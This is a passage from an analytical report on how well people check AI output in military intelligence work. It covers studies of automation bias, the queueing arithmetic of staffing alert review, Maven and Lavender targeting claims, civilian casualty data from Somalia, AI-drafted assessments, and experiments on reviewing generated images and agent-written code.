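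The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category in the same table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the definitions in the instructions. One suggestion was correct for a technical reason that few of them understood, and only 21% accepted it. Accuracy on that item was low because people couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right, which has little to do with trust in machines.

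Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors, and sceptics were more accurate overall. (Some had reported their attitudes in a survey a week earlier.) But only three in seven of the suggestions that counted were right. That makes r / (1 − r) 0.75, so scepticism improves the total even if it makes people reject right and wrong suggestions to the same extent. If the machine had been right 90% of the time, the same sceptics might well have done worse than the enthusiasts, so this result doesn't justify an intelligence service choosing reviewers because they dislike AI.

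Also, no group read the tables without suggestions, so some of the errors people missed may have been ones they would have made alone.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies compare. Beck and colleagues compared people's answers with the truth but had no human adviser as a baseline. The published results on the Israeli personnel compare a human source with a machine, but don't compare the personnel's decisions with the truth. The same people could easily show aversion in one design and automation bias in the other if they preferred human advice but still missed many of the machine's errors. The aircraft survey included both comparisons, and its cadets treated human and machine advisers about the same. Apparent automation bias may often be a willingness to take advice from any source.

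Stakes are the most popular explanation for the rest, and "Black Box Warfare" supports it, because the gap between sources grew with the expected harm within that study. Offering the online workers a small bonus for being in the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. But high stakes don't always make people reject a machine. A person afraid of killing civilians has a reason to hesitate when software recommends a strike, and would have the same reason to agree when it identifies an airliner. An analyst afraid of missing a launcher has a reason to confirm doubtful alerts. In each case the person is avoiding the mistake they fear more, and whether that looks like bias or aversion depends on what the machine recommended.

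The effects of expertise are hard to separate from those of having a stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the bias. The bonus in the emissions experiment did not help, which makes this explanation less convincing, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Lack of knowledge seems at least as likely a cause, since the workers did well on errors they could see and badly on errors they had to understand.

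Effort is the best-tested explanation, but it has two parts that work differently. Checking whether the advice was right took little effort for a wrong digit and a lot for a broken definition. Rejecting advice also takes effort, which Beck and colleagues varied at random by making people type a correction. Only the effort of rejecting advice has a clear experimental effect here, and it was modest. On a watch, an analyst might confirm an alert with one click but have to write a reason to dismiss it. The emissions experiment suggests that this rule would lead to more false reports and fewer missed launchers, and reversing the rule would probably reverse the effect.

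The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. In the aircraft survey, people changed their answers about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave people less time, made the aircraft less visible, and always came last, so any of the three could explain the increase. The increase was about as large after advice from a human as after advice from an AI. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time. The Vincennes crew, under far greater pressure, did the opposite. Perhaps hurried people fall back on the answer they already have in mind, whether it is the machine's or their own.

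That would make the order of events important. In the aircraft survey, participants gave an answer first and were reminded of it on screen before making a final choice. Most kept their first answer. The online workers saw the AI's figure before they had formed a view, and missed between 18% and 69% of its errors, depending on the type. Judging first may protect people from a machine's mistakes, but may also make them keep their own. These two experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from the order, because their tasks, participants and errors all differed. A proper test would give one group of analysts the same advice and have half of them answer before seeing it. Order can't be the whole explanation, because the Israeli personnel saw the source along with the information and still preferred the human source.

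Most alert queues resemble the emissions task more than the aircraft survey. The analyst sees the machine's label first, can confirm it with little effort and has a strong reason not to miss anything. On this evidence, automation bias is the more likely problem in a queue, while aversion is more likely when an officer has to approve a strike on a machine's recommendation. The rates in these studies won't apply to either setting, because the advice was wrong half the time in the aircraft survey and more often in the emissions task. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate.

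All of these tasks were also short. The online workers spent about nine minutes on their ten tables, slightly less than the cadets spent on the whole survey. Beck and colleagues suspect that typing corrections would feel more burdensome as a task went on, so people would let more of the AI's errors through. The students in the two-hour drone simulation instead confirmed fewer recommendations as they tired. An analyst in the eighth hour of a shift might accept more of the AI's output or less of it.

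## Fewer analysts and more items to review

A rested analyst with sensible doubts about the software can still miss a launcher if they never reach the alert or have only a few seconds to review it. How often this happens depends on how many items arrive and on the team's review capacity, the number of items it can examine properly in a given time.

### Six hundred alerts an hour

If a classifier sent a team 600 alerts an hour and each took 45 seconds to review, the team would have 7.5 hours of work to do every hour. Ten analysts would be busy 75% of the time. Six could review only 480 alerts an hour, so they would fall behind by 120 an hour and end an eight-hour shift with 960 alerts unopened. To keep up, they would have to cut each review to 36 seconds.

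Whether they should hurry depends on how much accuracy they lose by spending nine fewer seconds on each alert. Suppose that 50 of the 600 alerts are real, about one in twelve as in the earlier example, and that analysts who take 45 seconds confirm 85% of the real ones they open. If the six analysts keep to 45 seconds, they open about 40 real alerts an hour and confirm 34. If they hurry and open everything, they confirm at least as many as long as their hit rate falls no lower than 68%. But if they keep to 45 seconds and skip the 120 alerts with the lowest scores, and only 4 of those are real, they confirm 39, and hurrying confirms more only if the hit rate stays above 78%. It could fall below that, since volunteers in the cyber-defence experiment missed far more attacks when the display updated twice as fast.

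Six analysts are plainly too few. Eight look like enough, because they can review 640 alerts an hour. But alerts don't arrive at an even pace, and some take longer than others. Nobody can save up a quiet minute for later, whereas a busy minute leaves a queue behind it. The Erlang C formula, which engineers first used for telephone exchanges, predicts how long the queue will be:

average wait = C × s / (n − a)

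Here n is the number of analysts, a is the hours of work that arrive each hour (7.5), s is the average review time, and C is the chance that every analyst is busy when an alert arrives. As the team shrinks, C rises and n gets closer to a, and both changes lengthen the wait. The table assumes that alerts arrive independently and that review times vary widely around 45 seconds.

| Analysts | Share of time busy | Chance that an alert has to wait | Average wait | Average number waiting |
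|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 31% | 6 seconds | 1 |
| 9 | 83% | 51% | 15 seconds | 3 |
| 8 | 94% | 81% | 73 seconds | 12 |

Cutting staff by 20%, from ten analysts to eight, makes the average wait about 13 times as long. With seven analysts, the queue keeps growing by 40 alerts an hour. Tiredness can have a similar effect. If night work adds nine seconds to each review, ten analysts are busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises from 6 seconds to 36. Real waits would probably be longer, because alerts tend to come in bursts, such as when a convoy passes under the camera.

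### What the spare time is for

When ten analysts are each idle for a quarter of the time, the idle time keeps the queue short and is the only time available for breaks and second opinions. But it adds up to two and a half analyst-hours every hour, so a manager may conclude that the team has two or three people too many.

A ten-minute break for each analyst would use an hour and 40 minutes of the team's two and a half spare hours. If a second analyst also checks every alert before it goes out as a report, the team needs time for second readings. If the first analyst confirms 85% of the 50 real alerts and 5% of the 550 false ones, about 70 alerts an hour need a second reading, which takes another 53 minutes. Breaks and second readings together take slightly more than the spare time, so even a team of ten could not do both without a growing backlog.

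If the second reader is as accurate as the first and judges independently, false reports drop from about 28 an hour to one or two. But the second reader also rejects some real targets, so correct reports drop from about 43 an hour to 36. A unit that stops using a second reader will send out many more false reports and miss slightly fewer targets.

To recover missed targets, second readers would have to review the alerts that the first readers dismissed. Reviewing the roughly 530 alerts dismissed each hour would take 6.6 hours of work, so the team would have to nearly double. Each hour, the second readers would find about six of the seven or eight missed targets and add about 26 false reports. This estimate is optimistic, because a launcher that was hard for one analyst to see will often be hard for the next for the same reason.

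Relief staff are easy to overlook because they aren't in the room. A seat staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If each analyst spends 32 hours a week at the screen after leave, training and sickness, each seat needs just over five people, and ten seats need about 53. If the unit loses ten of those analysts, it can fill only eight seats. It can keep all ten open if the remaining analysts each spend 39 hours a week at the screen, but the Air Force surveys linked longer hours to exhaustion.

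### Setting the threshold for the team

No plausible number of analysts could look at everything. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. If he meant working years, keeping up would take about 31,000 people. Maxar sells imagery, so the estimate may be high, but even a tenth of that number would be too many to hire. Software therefore has to select what analysts see, and the quality of its selection depends partly on how much they can review.

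Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) give an invented example in their RAND report, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*. An imagery analyst receives 10,000 images a day but has time to look at only 100. Ten of the 10,000 are useful, so an analyst who picks at random finds one useful image every ten days on average.

They then compare two classifiers. The first flags 62% of the useful images and correctly ignores 98% of the rest. It flags about 206 images, roughly six of them useful, so the 100 that the analyst opens contain three useful ones on average. The second flags only 10% of the useful images but correctly ignores 99% of the rest, and the analyst finds one useful image a day. An agency that chose by accuracy would buy the second classifier, even though the analyst would find fewer useful images with it. Its accuracy is 99%, against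 98% for the first, because nearly all the images are useless and it wrongly flags fewer of them.

The model behind these figures is short. Let N be the number of items that arrive and U the number that are useful. The classifier flags F items, T of which are useful, and the team can open M. If the team can't get through all the flagged items, it finds

M × T / F

and if it finishes them and goes on to open unflagged items at random, it finds

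T + (M − F) × (U − T) / (N − F)

Analysts therefore find targets at a steady rate until they run out of flagged items, and then the rate falls sharply. The next table applies the model to the earlier example of 10,000 video segments with 20 targets. The classifier flagged 218 segments containing 18 targets at the strict threshold, and 618 containing 19 at the looser one.

| Segments the team can open | Targets among them, strict threshold | Targets among them, looser threshold |
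|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 3 |
| 218 | 18 | 7 |
| 400 | 18 | 12 |
| 618 | 18 | 19 |

The looser threshold helps only a team that can open nearly everything it flags. For a team that can open 218 segments, it would cut the number of targets in those segments from 18 to 7. Adding staff at the strict threshold would achieve almost nothing, because a team that opens 618 segments instead of 218 would draw the extra 400 from nearly 10,000 segments that contain only two targets.

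Ish and colleagues conclude that under most conditions a classifier should flag exactly as many items as people can read. This holds if each further batch of flagged items contains a smaller share of useful ones than the last, which is usually true. In a test on a real classifier, a team able to read 40% of the items would have found anywhere from 40% of the useful ones to nearly all of them, depending on the threshold. At the best thresholds, reading 20% of the items was enough to find about 90% of the useful ones, and finding nearly all of them required reading 40%. But this classifier compared pairs of questions from Quora, and the researchers set the share of useful items at 15%. Targets in drone video would normally be much rarer and might be harder to recognise.

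Much of the loss in the table comes from assuming that analysts open flagged items in random order. If the software sorts the queue by score and analysts start at the top, they read the 218 highest-scoring segments whatever the threshold is, just as they would if it were set to flag 218. Nobody then has to change the threshold when an analyst is out sick, as long as the scores rank more likely targets higher and the items can wait.

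Alerts on a live watch often can't wait, and there the rule would send analysts too many. Six analysts who can review 480 alerts an hour should not receive 480, because a team that is busy all the time builds up a queue that never clears. The classifier should send about 400 an hour, which would keep them busy about 83% of the time. Ish and colleagues acknowledge that their model suits items that arrive in batches and does not describe warning systems well.

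The model also counts every useful item that an analyst opens as found, and it has no term for fatigue or haste. If longer queues make analysts miss more of the useful items they open, the best threshold is stricter than the model's.

Horvitz's rule from the first section sets the threshold by comparing the harm from a needless alert with the harm from a missed target. Ish and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies can measure both in the same units, since a false missile warning disrupts a base's work and a missed one kills people. They treat the analyst's time as fixed and ask how many targets are still missed when it runs out. The two approaches are similar when time is short, because the main harm from a needless alert is then the real target that the analyst doesn't get to. Every cut in staff increases that harm, so the threshold should rise too. Ish and colleagues accordingly advise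 retuning a classifier whenever a budget or a change of duties alters how much people can review.

### Several video feeds at once

Live video has no queue. When staff leave, each remaining analyst has more windows to watch, and a target that nobody looks at in time is missed.

Suppose that an analyst looks at each window in turn for five seconds and that a launcher stays in view for 20. The chance of at least a glimpse is

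P = (v + t) / (n × t)

up to a maximum of 1, where v is how long the launcher is visible, t is the length of each look and n is the number of windows. With four windows, the analyst always gets a glimpse. The chance is 63% with eight windows and 42% with twelve, and some of those glimpses last less than a second. (Movement at the edge of vision can draw the eye, so people may do better than this with a vehicle crossing open ground.)

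The watchkeeping experiments don't establish how many sources one person can safely watch. People missed targets whether they watched two street cameras or as many as 36 sources. None of these experiments compared how serving analysts performed with different numbers of drone feeds. A unit would need that comparison before deciding that one person could cover four feeds instead of two.

### What the Maven figures count

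The best-known claim about staffing comes from a series of US Army exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven Smart System and about 20 people, showed it could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many people regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

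Probasco's team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees are unnamed, and most had built or used the system. The exercises start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, so nobody was shooting back and no civilians were mixed in with the enemy. The brief is meant to explain how the Army developed the software, and the team deliberately left out operational details. It doesn't define the "performance" that the two cells had in common or give a count of wrong targets for either.

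The two headcounts may not cover the same work. At least 21 companies helped build and adjust the software, and their employees aren't among the 20. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it. This is encouraging evidence that users can notice when a classifier gets worse, but a watch team without developers nearby would have had to use the weakened algorithm for longer.

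Army leaders hope that the system will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. Twenty people would each have to make 50 decisions an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each decision. If two people had to review every target, each person would have 36 seconds per target.

The other widely quoted figure comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven*. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites her book, in which an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase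 from computer vision. The two fivefold figures may be versions of the same estimate.

"Process" could mean checking a target, among other things. If a person needed ten minutes to check each one, 1,000 targets a day would take about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would take 104. With only 21 people, each of the 5,000 targets would get two minutes. The public accounts don't give the number of people who check targets or the time each check takes.

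The military says that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson argues that the steps before it now move so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what they see. She describes an Army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it gives is the size of the cell and the number of targets. Manson's targeter is a single case, and the recommendations the targeter accepted could have been correct. Neither account compares the accepted targets with what was really there.

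Public figures on accuracy are older and much less favorable. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that the first Maven models detected objects with below 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. It is unclear whether these figures refer to the share of real objects that the models found or the share of detections that were correct. The difference matters for staffing, because if fewer than 30% of detections were correct, people spent most of their checking time on false alerts, and if the models found fewer than 30% of the objects, people had to keep watching the raw video. Current models are probably much better, but output figures can't show by how much.

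### Staff cuts at the agencies

US intelligence agencies have been losing staff while they adopt AI tools. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the Trump administration planned to cut about 1,200 posts at the CIA over several years and thousands more at other agencies, including the National Security Agency. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would cut her office by more than 40%.

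Gabbard called her office bloated and inefficient and complained of leaks and politicised intelligence. The CIA described its changes as a way to bring in renewed energy. Neither gave AI as the reason for the staff cuts. Officials may still expect software to make up for some of the lost work, but they would need to measure whether it can.

The totals are a poor guide to how many people now review alerts, because they cover every kind of post and Gabbard's office mostly coordinates the work of other agencies. Like the ten-person team that shrinks to eight or six, a unit that lost reviewers would have to send its analysts fewer alerts or accept longer waits and faster reviews.

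### Somalia before and after Maven

If checking got worse as output grew, the effects might show up in who was killed. Shabibi (2026) looked for signs of this in *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) covers the same investigation. According to Manson's book, Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces in Somalia, in December 2017. The study compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to US forces in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. The counts in the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

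| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more frequent strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So more frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

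Software that finds more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes, but US policy also changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the new rules were looser. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and strike-cell analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 recalls "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes". He says crews in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before they fired, while crews in Africa had to meet fewer. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths even without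 the software.

Separating the software's effect from that of the rules would require comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases. The study's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, is sound, but it is not evidence that AI increased harm.

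Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon, but the military has long disputed the scale of the harm. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. The command's internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks by the US and its allies that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

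Shabibi also describes a case in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, most US surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

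If Barakat's account is right, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle, which was the task it was built for. Someone still had to work out who was in it, with little time and during a raid. A classifier that finds more vehicles gives people more of these judgements to make, and the judgements are the slow part of the work.

### Review speed in Iran and Gaza

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is about one every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 340 a day over the whole period. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days took seconds.

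None of this shows how long anyone spent on a target. Planners may have prepared and checked many of the first day's targets before the war began, so dividing a day by 1,000 doesn't give the time spent reviewing each one. Cooper did not say that the process cut to seconds was a person examining evidence. The most specific claim comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that intelligence now reaches a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. That is the time it takes to deliver a warning, and shortening it need not reduce the time an analyst has to check the warning and could even increase it. Brennan's concern is that analysts must still know when to question what the machine recommends.

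Direct accounts of review times exist for Gaza, but they conflict. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted unnamed intelligence officers on the Lavender system. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Officers said they used this time mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently.

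Both sides could be partly right, since a rule may require an independent check that some officers skip when hundreds of names are waiting. Logs of when each officer opened and approved each name would settle the disagreement, but the military has not published any. Even those logs would not show why an officer spent only 20 seconds on a name. More staff would help if the officer had too many names to check, but an officer whose commander had decided that 20 seconds was enough would probably spend no longer with half as many names.

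### What inquiries have blamed

One US military review comes close to blaming workload. On 1 April 2018, an American drone strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. The review, which a journalist obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, found that analysts were "under perceived pressure" to carry out the strike as quickly as possible, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023). The analysts also disagreed about who was in the vehicle and how many people there were. Sahan Journal adds that the review found they had followed standard procedures.

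These accounts of the review describe time pressure, but not a long queue or a lack of sleep. They also don't mention Maven, although the strike took place four months after the software reportedly reached Somalia. The case does show a limit to what extra readers can achieve. Second readers are there to bring out disagreement, but the strike went ahead even though several people had looked at the same video and disagreed.

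An older case, from before analysts had classifiers to help them, has a stronger link to workload. In February 2010, US helicopters killed 23 Afghan civilians after a Predator crew failed to pass on important information about the people on the ground. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Air Force and Army officials blamed information overload, because the crew had been handling drone video alongside dozens of text messages and radio exchanges. The officials gave this explanation after the event, and nobody had measured the crew's workload. Software that analyzes the video might have helped the crew or given them more messages to handle.

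Neither case ties an error to fatigue. Future investigators may find it harder to identify a cause, because even the use of AI can be uncertain afterwards. In February 2024 the US bombed targets in Iraq, and Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to find them. Airwars identified one of the dead as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. But The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command afterwards said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes. If a command can't say whether software flagged a target, it is unlikely to know how many other alerts the analyst had waiting or how long the analyst had been awake.

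## Written assessments drafted or checked with AI

An analyst who approves an assessment drafted by a language model may not have read the reports that contain the evidence for it, whereas an analyst who confirms an alert has the evidence on the screen. The CIA's OSIRIS platform already summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. A blog post, UjasusiBlog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026), reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced in April 2026 that a machine had written an entire intelligence report. The announcement doesn't show how closely people reviewed the report.

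### Why a draft is harder to check

Suppose a draft contains the judgement that a brigade is likely to move its launchers to the border within three months. An analyst can replay footage to find out whether an alert was real, but cannot find out whether this judgement was right until the three months are up, and perhaps not even then. The brigade might stay where it is because its commander changed his mind, or because somebody read the assessment and warned him off.

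An assessment may also contain a faulty inference even though no single sentence is wrong. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a brigade is about to move, and a report of fuel deliveries is three times as likely to arrive if it is as if it isn't. The report triples the odds of a move from 1:3 to 1:1, which raises the chance to 50%. A second, independent report of the same kind would raise it to 75%, but if both reports come from one source, the second adds nothing and the chance should stay at 50%. A reviewer who compared each sentence with its citation would find both reports quoted correctly and could miss the error.

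If a draft makes 30 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, about 45% of such drafts will contain at least one error (assuming the errors are independent). Checking all 30 claims at four minutes each takes two hours. If a draft contains one error, a reviewer who has time to check only ten claims, picked at random, has a one-in-three chance of finding it.

Much of an analyst's reasoning has never appeared in the finished document. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* lists alternative hypotheses and source biases among the things usually left out. A reviewer can ask a colleague what they considered and rejected. The reviewer can also ask a language model, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the draft. Reviewers also get little warning from the prose, because a model can write just as smoothly about a claim with no support,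 whereas a colleague who is unsure of the evidence often writes a vague or clumsy paragraph.

### What counts as a good assessment

US agencies judge written analysis by Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007. Its nine standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating reported information from the analyst's assumptions, analysing alternatives and making accurate judgements. Decision quality here covers four of these: accuracy, the calibration of stated probabilities, sourcing, and the treatment of alternatives.

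Judgements are well calibrated if events that analysts give a 75% chance happen about 75% of the time. The directive assigns probability ranges to words so that readers can tell what chance an analyst has in mind, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reproduces NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60% to 90%. An 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one. If a model merged the two reports, it could copy "likely" correctly but change the probability that readers take it to mean.

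A common measure of probability judgements is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is q, the score will average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and the second is unavoidable. In the brigade example, a draft that gives 75% when the evidence supports 50% will average about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a draft that gives 50%. But when the brigade moves, which is half the time, the exaggerated draft scores better, at 0.06 against 0.25. A supervisor who judged drafts one outcome at a time would often praise the draft with the worse probability.

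A reviewer can check a draft's sourcing and its treatment of alternatives on the day it arrives. Establishing its accuracy takes months, and measuring calibration takes both months and many judgements.

### Fifty articles in thirty minutes

Nitzl's team ran one of the few randomised experiments on AI assistance in written analysis. They recruited 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence and security studies in Germany and randomly gave each either an AI tool or an ordinary search box. The team excluded one person for technical reasons, which left 14 in the AI group and 15 in the search group.

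The participants had to brief a commander on the poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria in April 2017, using 50 news articles, some of them in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. Every article mentioned Syria and poison gas, but only about a third were directly useful. They spent 25 minutes answering questions in a few key points, citing at least one source for each answer. They then had five minutes to rate how likely various statements were to be true and how confident they were in those ratings.

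The tool answered questions in full sentences with references, summarised the articles, and marked names, places and dates. The control group used the same interface with keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Seven experienced military analysts supplied the answer key, working without the tool or a time limit.

| Average score | With the AI tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 7.1 | 4.6 |
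| Longer, mostly factual answers | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Answers that needed an argument | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Total | 18.2 | 11.5 |

The difference in the total score is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but its size is very uncertain. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points, so the tool may have raised the score only modestly or doubled it.

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool helps mainly with direct, factual questions, and helps less as the information becomes more ambiguous. They may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. The tool group also scored about 40% higher on the questions that needed an argument, though no difference on them was statistically significant. With groups of 14 and 15 people, a study has about a three-in-four chance of detecting a large difference of one standard deviation, and it will usually miss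 a medium one. Most of the questions that needed an argument also came late, when both groups were running out of time.

The tool group's ratings of likelihood were about 18% closer to the experts' than the control group's. The paper reports this as significant (p = 0.047), but a standard t-test on the same averages gives about 0.06, so it is a borderline result. The two groups did not differ significantly in how close their confidence ratings came to the experts', which counts slightly against the fear that fluent answers make people overconfident. Both groups were less confident than the experts, who had taken nearly four hours on average. (The paper compares those four hours with the tool group's 30 minutes as a sign that AI saves time. The control group had 30 minutes too, so the comparison is no evidence about the tool.)

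These measures cover only part of decision quality. Agreement with seven experts is a reasonable stand-in for accuracy on the number of casualties, but a weaker one on disputed questions such as who released the gas. The study did not separately score how well participants dealt with alternatives. All the participants were students, and one member of the research team worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

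Two trick questions show more about how errors get into a draft. The first was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. The second was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas, and the experts' answer key accepted "nothing". The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that could pass for an answer. Requiring a cited source would not catch such an error, since the passage and its reference are both real. The team had also found that when the model summarized articles in its own words, it added facts from its training data that the articles did not contain, so they used summaries made mostly by cutting words from the articles.

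### Real and generated photographs

Some errors come from the source material, before anyone starts to write. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had examined the bridge, and 32 services ran late. An analyst drafting or checking an assessment may have to decide whether to rely on such an image.

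Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged whether 40 images of people were real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute talk on telltale flaws, and then judged 40 more. About half of the first 40 images were AI-generated. The talk covered distorted hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and scenes that made no cultural sense. After the team dropped images that participants had seen before, 2,544 judgements remained.

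The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, and by 14.2 points on real images. Both figures appear to be wrong, although the training does seem to have worked. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse, so trained and untrained analysts judged the same pictures. The paper's regression table gives these rates:

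| | Set A, untrained to trained | Set B, untrained to trained | Average gain | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% to 78% | 68% to 73% | 5.5 points | 9 points |
| Real images | 67% to 71% | 61% to 63% | 3 points | 14 points |
| Generated images | 78% to 87% | 77% to 84% | 8 points | 4 points |

The published figure is the difference between the two groups' gains. If training adds T points and picture set A is D points easier than set B, analysts who moved from A to B gained T − D, and those who moved from B to A gained T + D. The difference between these gains is 2D, which depends only on the relative difficulty of the picture sets. The effect of training is the average of the gains, T. The groups gained about 1 point and 10 points, so T is about 5.5.

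A separate analysis in the same paper supports the smaller figure. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), and analysts became slightly readier to call an image generated, though that shift could be due to chance. If most of the improvement had been on real images, they would have become less ready to do so. This suggests the talk mainly helped analysts to recognise fakes, without visibly harming their judgement of real images. That is still better than the result of an earlier experiment that Kamali and colleagues cite, in which training improved detection of generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real ones by 5 points.

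Before training, the analysts did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study with the same pool of images. After training, they still mistook about a third of the real pictures for fakes. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 were AI-generated, analysts with these rates would catch about nine and wrongly reject more than 320 genuine ones. So many false alarms rule out screening every picture by eye, though the skill might still help when an assessment depends on a single image. The team tested people straight after the talk and used generators from 2024, so the gain may fade, or may already be smaller against newer fakes.

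### Checking an agent's work

The controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to reviewing a finished draft. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, none of them recruited as intelligence analysts, each completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks and had a visible failure, which the automatic checks reported, in two others. It had a silent defect in the last two, where it broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

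They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The counts at each stage show that they had not stopped checking.

| Stage reached, of 71 silent defects | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
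| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

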